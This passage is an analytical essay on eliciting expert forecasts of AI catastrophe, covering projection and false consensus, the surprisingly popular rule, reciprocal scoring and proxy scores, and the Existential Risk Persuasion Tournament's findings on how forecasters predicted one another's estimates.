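In both versions, all four members of a group had the same information, so their predictions should not have depended on their own choices. Among groups whose members had made different choices, predictions leaned away from people's own choices in seven of the nine groups that learned the number directly, but towards them in all ten groups that had to work it out. The reward was the same in both versions, so money alone does not prevent projection. People who had to work out the number also spent less time on their predictions (59 seconds against 77), which suggests that few of them tried to work it out.

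Krueger and Clement think people make this mistake because they treat their own view as special, while Engelmann and Strobel think people overlook evidence that takes effort to find. People were told about the twenty agreeable Stanford students and didn't have to look for that evidence, which favours the first explanation. But they were imagining the whole situation and gained nothing by being accurate.

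On either explanation, we should expect experts to project their own views onto their colleagues, because they rarely have a list of their colleagues' opinions. Organisers could provide one, but if everyone knew how the panel had voted, everyone would predict the vote correctly and no answer would be surprisingly popular.

### Underestimating agreement

People can also make the opposite mistake, *false uniqueness*, which means underestimating how many others share one's view or behaviour. A person shows false uniqueness when she treats her own choice as a sign that others will choose differently. The participants in the lottery experiment who gave their own choice too little weight did not show it, because they still treated that choice as a slight sign that others would choose the same.

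*Pluralistic ignorance* occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most members believe. It can exist alongside the false consensus effect. In an example from Ross and colleagues, abusive and non-abusive parents may both underestimate how common child abuse is, even if the abusive parents give the higher estimate.

Suppose 60% of a panel privately think a technology is dangerous, but few of them say so. The worried members guess that 40% of the panel are worried, and the others guess 25%. This is a false consensus effect because the worried members give the higher figure, yet both groups mistake a majority for a minority. The average guess is 34%, so "dangerous" is surprisingly popular by 26 points. This gap arises only because people keep their worry to themselves, and it would be the same whether or not the technology is dangerous.

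### What projection does to the surprisingly popular rule

When people on opposite sides of a question assume that others agree with them, their errors may partly cancel out in the average guess. Data Colada, a blog about behavioural research, describes a study in which people guessed what others had bought at the grocery shop. Individuals' guesses were biased towards their own purchases, but the average guess had a correlation of 0.95 with the truth. The averages could still all be several points too high or too low, because correlation only measures how closely they rise and fall with the truth. An error of that size can change which answer wins under the surprisingly popular rule.

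We can see when this happens by adding projection to the two-world example. We assume each person predicts a weighted average of what she should predict and her own vote, which counts as 100% for "yes" and 0% for "no". If the two have equal weight, a yes-voter who should predict a 78% yes vote predicts 89%, and a no-voter who should predict 66% predicts 33%.

If everyone gives their own vote the same weight, *λ*, the calculation is simple. The average of everyone's own votes is the actual yes vote, *A*. If the average prediction should be *P*, projection changes it to (1 − *λ*)*P* + *λA*, and the gap between the vote and the prediction becomes:

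*A* − [(1 − *λ*)*P* + *λA*] = (1 − *λ*)(*A* − *P*)

The gap shrinks as *λ* grows but never changes sign, so projection cannot reverse the verdict if everyone projects equally. Unequal projection is a bigger problem for the rule, so Krueger and Clement's finding that people with unusual answers project no more than others is reassuring, although it comes from statements about personality.

| True answer | Who projects | Weight on own vote | Actual yes vote | Average predicted yes vote | Surprisingly popular answer |
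|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | nobody | 0 | 60% | 73.2% | no |
| no | everyone | 0.8 | 60% | 62.6% | no |
| no | only no-voters | 0.6 | 60% | 57.4% | yes (wrong) |
| yes | nobody | 0 | 90% | 76.8% | yes |
| yes | everyone | 0.8 | 90% | 87.4% | yes |
| yes | only yes-voters | 0.8 | 90% | 92.6% | no (wrong) |

Suppose "no" is true and only the informed 40% who vote "no" project, giving their own vote a weight of *λ*. The average prediction of the "yes" share is then 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × (1 − *λ*) × 66%. If *λ* is more than one half, this falls below the actual 60%, and the rule wrongly picks "yes". The minority can project more without causing this error if the majority projects too. If yes-voters give their own vote a weight of one half, the rule picks "no" as long as no-voters give theirs a weight of less than three quarters.

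Suppose "yes" is true and only the 90% who answer correctly project their view onto others. The average prediction of the share answering "yes" is then 0.9 × (78% + *λ* × 22%) + 0.1 × 66%. If *λ* is more than two thirds, this exceeds the actual share of 90%, so "no" wins.

Even equal projection does some harm, because it shrinks the gap and makes the result easier for other errors to overturn. One such error is carelessly guessing 50%, which favours the majority's answer. When "no" is true and nobody projects, the rule still picks "no" with up to about 57% of respondents guessing this way. If the other respondents give their own vote half the weight in their predictions, "yes" wins once about 40% guess carelessly.

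### Does the minority know it is one?

This suggests a way to tell the two kinds of minority apart. An informed minority should know that it is outnumbered and predict the majority's vote well, while a minority that merely projects its views onto others should overestimate its share.

The test works well for ideal reasoners because they always underestimate the vote for the right answer, so a side that overestimates its own share must be wrong. In the two-world example, no-voters predict that 34% will vote no. The actual share is 40% if they are right and 10% if they are wrong, so they overestimate it only when they are wrong.

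Real people are harder to judge. With the sandwich boards, both groups overestimated how many others would make the same choice they did. Students who refused expected 67% of people to refuse, and 40% did. Students who agreed expected 62% to agree, and 60% did.

Even a little projection can make the test fail. If informed no-voters give their own vote a weight of only 10%, they predict a no vote of 40.6%, just above the actual 40%, so they appear to be the side that is wrong. The surprisingly popular rule still works when the same people give their own vote a weight of up to 50%, because it also uses the majority's predictions. We could instead compare how far each side overestimates its own share of the vote, but careless answers could easily hide the difference. If everyone gives their own vote a weight of 50%, no-voters overestimate their share by 27 points and yes-voters by 29.

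People's belief that they are in a minority is not enough to show that most others disagree with them. Dawes describes a study in which students in Oregon guessed how most Berkeley students had answered personality questions. Their guesses were quite accurate when they thought the majority shared their own answer, but no better than chance when they thought it did not. An organiser should therefore check a minority's predictions against the actual vote.

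Even this check can mislead. The no-voters might all work at one laboratory, where everybody has seen the same alarming test result, and assume that researchers elsewhere have heard about it. If they therefore predict a no vote of 70%, the average predicted yes vote is 58.8%, just below the actual 60%, and "yes" wins. The no-voters lose despite having excellent evidence about the question, because they have poor evidence about what their colleagues believe. *Homophily and minority size explain perception biases in social networks* (2017) attributes such misjudgments to the size of the minority and to people's tendency to associate with others like themselves (homophily).

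Conversely, a misinformed group can pass the test. Ross and colleagues remark that someone who wants to start a revolution usually knows that most people don't. He would know this just as well if his reasons were bad. The dispute over AI and extinction is public, so members of a minority can learn from the news that they are outnumbered.

Such a group's answer still loses under the surprisingly popular rule unless the majority overestimates its own size, as it did with the believers in the secret society.

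Publicity can also make a group look larger than it is. According to *Adherence to Misinformation on Social Media Through Socio-Cognitive and Group-Based Processes* (2022), analytical people are better at detecting misinformation but share less news online, so a vocal minority that believes false stories may dominate what others see. A vocal minority that is right could also look larger than it is. Suppose the informed no-voters campaign so visibly that yes-voters predict a yes vote of 55% instead of 78%. The average prediction falls to 59.4%, and "yes" wins, even though the no-voters have made no mistake.

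The weight the test deserves depends on how often informed and mistaken minorities pass it. For illustration, if half of informed minorities and a fifth of mistaken ones passed, a pass would multiply the odds that a minority is informed by 2.5, and a fail would multiply them by about 0.6. We can't learn the real rates for experts on distant risks from experiments on students.

### Agreement that leaves evidence unused

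"False consensus" has a different meaning in information theory, where *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) uses it for an agreement that leaves some of the group's private evidence unused. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob each flip a fair coin in private, and the question is whether the coins landed differently. Each has seen only one coin, so both say 50%. They agree immediately and would learn nothing by continuing to exchange probabilities, even though the two coin results together would give the answer.

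Nobody in this example is projecting. If we asked Alice and Bob for meta-predictions, each would correctly predict that the other will say 50%. There is no minority to identify, and the meta-predictions match the forecasts, so comparing the two cannot reveal the answer.

Kong and Schoenebeck prove that this cannot happen when people's private evidence is independent given the answer, an assumption also made in the theorem behind the surprisingly popular rule. In that case, once each person's evidence has almost nothing to add on its own, all of it together can add only a little, at most that small amount multiplied by the number of people. The coins break the condition because, once we know that they landed differently, we can work out how one fell by looking at the other.

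*Multistable Perception, False Consensus, and Information Complements* (Kong, 2023) applies the same idea to a drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. In this model, parts of the brain exchange information much as Alice and Bob do, and we see a stable image when those parts agree. Two such agreements can contradict each other only if at least one leaves out some of the evidence.

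Some pieces of evidence about AI may also matter only in combination. One expert might know that a system can copy itself, and another that a company plans to run it without supervision. Either fact alone might not change anyone's forecast much, but both together might. Asking these experts for their reasons could bring the two facts together, but asking them to predict each other's forecasts would not.

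## Does skill at predicting other forecasters mark out the better forecasters?

Organisers can also use meta-predictions to score the forecasters. *Intersubjective accuracy* is how well someone predicts other people's forecasts, rather than events. An organiser can measure it as soon as everyone has answered, even on a question about 2100, so it might substitute for a track record, which nobody has for AI catastrophe.

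In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) built a payment scheme on this idea. An organiser divides people with strong forecasting records into two teams that cannot communicate, and pays each member more the closer her answer is to the other team's median. If the other team is careful and accurate, the best way to predict its median should be to work out the right answer.

Each forecaster gives a single answer, which has to serve as both their own forecast and their prediction of others' forecasts. The organiser therefore can't compare the two, which the surprisingly popular rule and pivoting require.

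### Three forecasters and a prize

People rewarded for matching each other's answers may settle on an easy one. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical in which Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a large prize only if all three answers match.

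There are three simple equilibria: everyone says 0, everyone says 100 million, or everyone says 500 million. In each, anyone who changed her answer alone would lose the prize. The organiser can't reject the lazy answers, because she doesn't know that careful work would produce 500 million.

To remove the two bad equilibria, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always works hard, and that Bob and Charlie know someone does, though not necessarily who. They also assume that the prize is worth the effort and that everyone expects serious work to lead to the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by saying 500 million, so Karger and colleagues conclude that this is the only equilibrium left.

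But if Bob expects Charlie to say 0, Bob can't win whatever he does, so he has no reason to work either. The real scheme also pays by the median, which is 0 if ten members of a team of eleven say 0, however hard the eleventh works. Forecasters therefore have a reason to work only if they expect most of the other team to work too. Karger and colleagues suggest ways to encourage this, such as recruiting people who care about their reputations, requiring visible contributions to team discussions, and having outside judges grade the reasoning. Keeping team membership anonymous makes it harder for friends on opposite teams to coordinate their answers.

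None of these measures helps if serious work leads different people to different answers. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, both camps worked for weeks, and their final estimates differed by more than a factor of 100.

### A test on questions with answers

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions about the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil and the number of earthquakes worldwide. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups, each with five $100 prizes but different rules for winning them. Seventeen superforecasters also answered the questions.

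| Group | People | Who won the prizes | Median error score (lower is better) | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accuracy incentive | 433 | People drawn at random | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Ordinary scoring | 423 | Those closest to the outcomes | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | Those closest to the superforecasters | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | Those closest to the outcomes | −0.87 | 135 minutes |

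The reciprocal scoring group did about as well as the ordinary scoring group, and both did better than the group with no incentive. On a second measure, which also accounted for people's stated uncertainty, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly but significantly worse (−0.51, against −0.61 for ordinary scoring).

The participants in this study predicted the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, not one another's, and they don't seem to have known how the superforecasters' forecasts would differ from their own. On seven of the ten questions, the group paid for accuracy had a median forecast closer to the superforecasters' median than the group paid to match the superforecasters did. For new COVID-19 cases in New York, for example, the superforecasters' median was 165, while the median was 217 in the group paid for accuracy and 243 in the group paid to match. People who can't tell how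 a panel's forecasts will differ from their own can do little except estimate the truth, which may be why the two incentives produced such similar results.

Private knowledge also had almost no role, because anyone could look up the figures and the organisers linked to past data for each question. The study shows that rewarding people for matching good forecasters can make them try harder, but it can't show how such rewards affect someone who knows something the panel doesn't.

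### Thirteen pandemic policies

The second study used reciprocal scoring for its intended purpose, on questions that could never be resolved. In the summer of 2020, 22 people with excellent forecasting records, in two teams, estimated how many Americans COVID-19 would kill that year and the next. They then estimated the deaths again under each of eleven policies and two combinations of policies, assuming that it began immediately and nothing else changed. The difference from the first estimate was the policy's expected effect. Asking only how many would die "if the government mandates masks" would have mixed the effect of the mandate with the severity of the epidemic, because a government is more likely to mandate masks when an epidemic is bad.

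The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Both thought the best option was to combine a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order. The combined median forecast was that this would save more than 40,000 lives that year. They expected a $20 billion prize for a vaccine to have almost no effect that year.

Agreement between the teams is weak evidence that they were right, because both had access to the same epidemiological models and news reports and could make the same mistake. Their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 was about 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but the country had recorded nearly 317,000 by the end of September. These errors are in forecasts of total deaths; to check the forecasts of policies' effects, Karger and colleagues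 could only compare the teams' ranking of policies with later studies. Those studies also found that banning large gatherings and tracing contacts did relatively little, but they found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy.

The study can't show that reciprocal scoring caused the agreement, because it had no third team paid in a different way. It does give some evidence about honesty. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their true beliefs, by about 15% on average.

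### Do people who agree with the crowd forecast better?

Intersubjective accuracy can identify skilled forecasters only if it correlates with accuracy about events. Much of the evidence comes from a simpler measure, the *proxy score*, which is the distance between a person's own forecast and the crowd's average, so it doesn't require anyone to predict others' forecasts.

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, compared ways of finding good forecasters, using data on 515 people from the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting tournament that first identified superforecasters. They scored each person on half of the questions that person had answered and checked accuracy on the other half. Proxy scores had a correlation of 0.60 with accuracy, compared with 0.74 for past accuracy and 0.27 for intelligence tests. People's ratings of their own expertise had no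 correlation with accuracy. Proxy scores were the most predictive of the measures that don't require waiting for outcomes.

In *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023) tested similar scores, called proxy scores, in an experiment where people forecast the same political, economic and COVID-19 events five times, three weeks apart. Their 2021 talk, *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, gives the details. Among the 175 people who took part in every round, the correlation between proxy scores and accuracy was 0.66. It fell to about 0.43 when the researchers took the scores from one set of questions and the accuracy from another. A single forecaster with a top proxy score did roughly as well as the average of a much larger group. But the scores worked mainly by filtering out people who made large errors, and a crowd of high scorers was no more accurate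 than a large crowd chosen at random.

These scores can measure skill more precisely than outcomes do, because outcomes depend partly on luck. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 90%. The first is right, but the second will score better whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. If the crowd's average is close to 70%, comparing both forecasters with the crowd ranks them correctly every time. In *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds*, a study of 894 people who made both forecasts and meta-predictions, intersubjective measures captured forecasting ability more efficiently than outcome-based scores.

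Actual meta-predictions show the same pattern. Helmer, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters*, asked people for their own forecast, then for what an average forecaster and a superforecaster would say. People who predicted others well also tended to forecast accurately themselves. The study also found some evidence that thinking about others' answers helped people improve their own.

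The study also tested whether people understood the limits of such predictions. Someone who expects superforecasters to say 60%, and trusts them more than herself, should change her own forecast to 60%. An AI researcher who predicts that superforecasters will say 0.4%, but still says 20%, must therefore think that she knows better than they do. Participants who recognised that their own forecast should be the most accurate of the three tended to be better forecasters.

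All of this evidence comes from questions on which the crowd did fairly well. If a crowd says 2% and the best estimate from all the evidence is 30%, a proxy score will rank a forecaster who says 1% above one who says 20%. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) states that proxy scores reflect accuracy as long as the proxy for the truth is unbiased. In 2017, Witkowski and colleagues recommended extremising the crowd's average to reduce its bias, but for AI catastrophe this would push the proxy towards zero.

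*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) relaxes the condition by estimating how often the crowd's signal is wrong and correcting the scores for it. In forecasts by more than 1,000 people on over 100 geopolitical events, the corrected scores came close to those calculated from outcomes. Geopolitical tournaments supply many similar questions from which to estimate such errors, but no comparable set exists for human extinction.

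Organisers may be able to find skilled forecasters quickly without using the crowd. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test of abilities such as reasoning about base rates. Scores on the test explain 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy. A correlation of 0.60 corresponds to explaining 36% of the variation, although the two figures come from different people and questions.

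### From pandemics to extinction

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed using reciprocal scoring for forecasts of existential risks. They call scores based on outcomes the gold standard and intersubjective scores the silver standard. In their main design, *shadowing*, organisers pair every long-range question with a second one about the other team's median forecast. Forecasters who estimate the probability of a catastrophe by 2050 would then learn within days how well they had predicted the other team's median.

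With shadowing, forecasters give both answers, so an organiser who used it would still have each person's own forecast. This is an important difference from the 2021 experiments.

Under the proposal, teams could predict not only probabilities but also which forecasting questions, explanations or policies another team would judge most useful. Those judgments have no outcome to check them against. Organisers would also ask questions about early warning signs that resolve within a few years. In 2015, experts nominated three such signs for a scenario in which AI disrupts white-collar work by about 2040.

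In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues would trust intersubjective scores only if they made estimates less erratic, reduced systematic bias, or predicted events that can be checked. The last is the most demanding test, but it can cover only near-future events. Following the news closely might make someone good at predicting both next year's events and her colleagues' opinions of them. For 2100, the same habit would tell her a lot about her colleagues' opinions but perhaps very little about what will happen.

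Atanasov and Himmelstein nevertheless expect intersubjective scores to be the most valuable kind in a tournament on existential risk, because outcomes arrive too late to help. XPT participants predicted others' forecasts in 2022, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that those who did so most accurately gave lower estimates of existential risk.

### The price of disagreeing

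The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards people for guessing the consensus. A forecaster with private evidence has a reason to leave it out of their forecast, because the other team won't have seen it.

The earlier coin example, with 30 shared flips and ten private ones for each person, shows how much private information can be lost. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, but only 40% of the shared flips were heads. If everyone reports honestly, the average is 45%. Suppose instead that the organiser pays people only to match the others. Someone who expects the rest to be honest should move her answer three quarters of the way back to 40%, since three quarters of the flips behind each of their estimates are shared. If everyone does this, the average falls to about 41%. If everyone expects that, it falls further, and in equilibrium everyone reports 40%.

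Waggoner and Chen proved in 2014 that schemes of this kind elicit common knowledge. Karger and colleagues cite the result, but their model avoids it by assuming that forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize, and that they have no shared evidence, only separate and unbiased private evidence. A forecaster's best guess about the truth is then also her best guess about the others' forecasts, so she reports it. When forecasters do share evidence, caring about the truth only partly helps. If the people watching the coin cared equally about the truth and the prize, their average would settle at about 43%. Pivoting could not correct that average, because the organiser would have only one answer from each person.

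Karger and colleagues discuss the objection using the example of an article in a language few people read. They propose using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A forecaster who has read it should therefore take it into account.

The remedy depends heavily on that 10%. Suppose the article justifies raising a forecast from 5% to 50%, and a single discovery is enough to raise the other team's median to 50%. The table shows which answer would then give a forecaster the best average score, if the penalty is the square of her answer's distance from the median.

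| Chance that a given member finds the article | Chance that the other team finds it | Most profitable answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | 49.8% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 22.8% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 7.2% |

The remedy works for evidence that an outsider could find by searching diligently, such as an obscure publication. An unpublished test result at an AI company belongs in the last row. If everyone who knows about the result is on one team, the other team cannot find it, however many members that team has.

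Even the table is optimistic, because the person who finds the article also has to persuade at least half of her team. Large teams spread information, but the adversarial collaboration showed that sharing information doesn't make people agree about how much it matters. A concerned expert paid to match a team of sceptics would do best to report the sceptics' number, even if everyone had read the same papers.

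Karger and colleagues address suspected bias by choosing panels with excellent records, so that nobody gains by assuming the other team is biased. This is convincing for questions like those on which the panel earned its record, but AI catastrophe is a different kind of question.

Asking people for their own forecasts separately from their predictions of others' forecasts removes much of the conflict. The table compares the proxy score with a score for predicting the average, using the earlier panel of 100 people, whose average forecast was 10%.

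| Respondent | Own forecast | Predicted average | Distance of own forecast from the average | Error in predicting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the majority | 2% | 6.5% | 8 points | 3.5 points |
| Minority member who knows she is outnumbered | 42% | 9% | 32 points | 1 point |
| Minority member who projects | 42% | 29% | 32 points | 19 points |

The proxy score penalises both minority members equally, and would do so even if they were right. The meta-prediction score ranks the one who knows she is outnumbered first and the one who assumes others share her view last. If the organiser pays only for the meta-prediction, neither has a reason to hide her own view. The Bayesian truth serum also rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

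A good meta-prediction score doesn't show that a dissenter is right, because someone who is wrong can also know that few others agree. Atanasov and Himmelstein warn that scores based on closeness to the consensus may miss accurate forecasters with unusual views. They describe 20 equally skilled forecasters, of whom 19 give the same answer and one gives a very different one. The lone forecaster may contribute more than any of the others, but checking this means measuring how much the crowd's accuracy changes without her, which can't be done until the outcomes are known.

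In a divided field, forecasters can instead be scored on how well they predict each school of thought separately. Karger and colleagues describe work by Scoblic and others, who distinguished four schools of opinion on China and argued that the best forecasters would be those who could predict what each school would say. On AI risk, forecasters could predict the median forecasts of the sceptics and the concerned. Such a score would reward understanding both camps without rewarding anyone for joining the larger one. But the participants in the adversarial collaboration already understood each other's arguments well, so high scores on both sides would be unlikely to show which side to believe.

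Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, try to protect private knowledge in another way. Forecasters report one after another, and the process may end at random after each report. The organiser then pays all but a few of them according to how close their predictions were to the final one. The final prediction can stand in for the truth because later forecasters have more information, including the earlier reports.

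*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* points out that this is not really a market, since everyone trades with the organiser. It raises stronger doubts about ordinary markets that settle on their own final price, and compares them to a bubble with no underlying value.

Under Srinivasan and colleagues' scheme, an expert who has seen an alarming test result could move the prediction from 5% to 50% and profit if later forecasters concluded that she had real information. If they thought she was just an enthusiast and moved the prediction back to 5%, she would lose money even if she was right.

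## What did the largest tournament on existential risk find about forecasters' views of one another?

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked 169 people to estimate the chance of human extinction and to predict what others would say. Those who predicted others' answers best tended to give lower estimates of the risk. People who were very worried about AI also overestimated how worried others were, as we would expect if they were projecting their own views. But both results have other possible explanations, and on the questions that have since resolved, the less worried forecasters were no more accurate than the rest.

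### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October. Its recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered to team superforecasters with specialists to study threats from AI, biology, climate change and nuclear war. The questions covered periods of less than three years, about ten years, or more than thirty years. A post by Hadshar and the institute says that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The two figures are probably swapped, since the post's tables include forecasts from 88 superforecasters. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

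The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams, where they could read one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss them in online comment threads and revise their own forecasts. Each team also summarised the main arguments its members had made. The institute awarded prizes for good written explanations of forecasts because it wanted participants to persuade one another as well as to forecast accurately.

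The table shows the median forecasts for AI. A "catastrophe" here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes the population falling below 5,000.

| By the end of | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, AI experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
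| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

Few participants changed their minds over the four months. Different expectations about how soon powerful AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk again, assuming that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high.

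The experts were not a random sample of their fields. Readers commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post introducing its 2023 report on the tournament, noted that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that an expert willing to spend months arguing with strangers about existential risk may also be unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

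### What participants predicted about one another

For questions about years after 2030, participants gave their own forecast, the forecast they expected from other superforecasters, and the forecast they expected from experts. For example, someone who put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1% might have predicted 0.5% for the superforecasters and 4% for the experts.

The institute rewarded long-range forecasting by scoring participants on how close their two predictions came to what each group actually said. This was close to the "shadowing" design that Karger and colleagues had proposed. It left participants free to report unusual forecasts of their own, but it also meant that nothing directly rewarded care in their own forecasts for 2100.

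### Better predictors gave lower estimates

The institute found that people with high intersubjective accuracy gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source it asked about. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, superforecasters in the top fifth for intersubjective accuracy put the risk of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while those in the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

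For AI alone, Hadshar compares the top fifth with everyone in the same group.

| Forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters, top fifth (16 people) | All superforecasters | AI experts, top fifth (5 people) | All AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 1.82% | 2.13% | 3% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 0.088% | 0.38% | 0.24% | 3% |

The typical AI expert's forecast of extinction was eight times the typical superforecaster's, but the ratio was less than three among those who were best at predicting others' views. If people who are better at predicting others' views also have better judgment about the future, this suggests that much of the experts' extra worry comes from the less skilled among them.

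The evidence for this is weak for experts. The 0.24% is the median of five forecasts, which is one person's forecast, so it could have been quite different if one or two other experts had been in the top fifth.

*The Returns to Science* chooses the lower of the two groups' forecasts for its estimate of the value of faster scientific progress. The first of its three reasons is intersubjective accuracy, and the second is that participants who were more pessimistic about AI were also more pessimistic about unrelated risks. Participants estimated the chance that, by 2100, a natural event such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The third of participants most concerned about AI gave 0.14%, and the least concerned third gave 0.01%, although worry about AI should have little bearing on asteroids. The report argues that pessimistic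 people are more likely to go into research on catastrophes, while superforecasters who are too optimistic get corrected when their forecasts fail.

Its third reason is the experts' record, but this evidence is weak, as the report itself says. Experts once estimated the chances of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, but only one took place. If the true expected number had been 2.75 and the attacks were independent, there would still have been about a 24% chance of seeing one or none.

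### The researchers' explanation

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of that risk. The proponents' own forecasts were particularly extreme only for the long range.

Karger and colleagues think both findings help explain why four months of discussion changed so little. Participants who weighed the evidence as Bayes' rule requires would be expected to move closer together. Their failure to do so is less puzzling if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where no outcome would show them to be wrong.

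Another possible explanation for the pattern over time is that some forecasters think AI becomes dangerous only once it surpasses human abilities. They would make ordinary forecasts about the next two years and alarming ones about 2100, so they could agree with less worried forecasters about the near term and still disagree about the long term. The two camps in the adversarial collaboration disagreed about timing in much this way.

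The tournament's format may also have contributed to the failure to persuade. One participant recalled in a comment on the institute's announcement that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten the details, and that other people's notes seemed hasty. Another would have preferred calls to comment threads. But the format cannot be the main explanation, because the adversarial collaboration gave people much more contact and changed their forecasts just as little. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said he saw no sign that people who had spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject would have agreed after 1,000.

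The proponents' overestimate is the most direct evidence of projection, but even ideal reasoners can overestimate the average forecast. Under the model behind the surprising overshoot method, doing so means only that a person's own forecast is too high, whether or not she has looked for evidence to confirm it.

The excuse is weaker in the XPT than in the model, because participants could read their teammates' forecasts and didn't have to rely on their own as a clue to what others believed. But each team was only a small part of the panel and may not have been typical of it.

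The Unjournal, which arranges public reviews of research, assessed the 2023 report in *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). In a later comment on the institute's announcement, it wrote that the journal version seemed to leave out several of the evaluators' major suggestions, including more statistical inference. The comment relied on *Deep Analysis*, a comparison written by the language model Claude and marked as unverified, and invited corrections. *Deep Analysis* also lists concerns about the high dropout rate and about showing participants earlier published forecasts, which might have influenced their answers.

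### How the scale can favour low forecasts

Part of the link between low estimates and accuracy about others' forecasts could come from measuring errors in percentage points. Suppose the true median forecast is 1%, and two participants' own forecasts are 0.05% and 20%, which differ from the median by a factor of twenty in opposite directions. Both project their own views onto others equally, each predicting a median halfway between her own forecast and the true median on a logarithmic scale. The first predicts 0.22% and the second 4.5%.

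The table adds three more people who project in the same way.

| Own forecast | Predicted median | Wrong by a factor of | Wrong in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.22% | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.2% | 0.45% | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 2.2% | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 4.5% | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The person at 20% understands the panel exactly as well as the person at 0.05%, but her error in percentage points is more than four times as large. In general, if one guess is too high by a factor of *r* and another is too low by the same factor, the high guess has an error *r* times as large in percentage points. If the score squares the errors, the high guess's error counts *r*² times as much, which here is 20 times. Someone who guesses too low can't be wrong by more than one percentage point, however badly she misjudges the others.

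A score in percentage points would therefore fill the bottom fifth with people who gave high forecasts, even if everyone projected equally. This could explain much of the 7% and 32% in the bottom fifths. A score based on ratios would be the same for the two people.

The scale alone does not explain why the top fifth's forecasts of AI extinction were so low. If everyone projected equally from their own forecasts, the best predictors on either scale would be people whose own forecasts ranged from 0.38% to 3%, the two medians they had to predict. The top fifths gave 0.088% and 0.24%, both below that range.

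A shared mistake about the starting point could account for this. Earlier published estimates of the risk were mostly higher than the superforecasters' median. Hadshar lists forecasts of 1.9% by 2100 from the forecasting website Metaculus and 5% by 2070 from the researcher Joseph Carlsmith. Suppose each participant first guessed that the superforecasters' median would be 1.6%, then moved halfway, in ratio terms, towards her own forecast. A participant whose own forecast was 0.088% would then predict about 0.38% and get the best possible score on that question, because her two errors cancelled out. If the true risk were 0.38%, a participant who forecast it correctly would predict a median of 0.78% and score worse.

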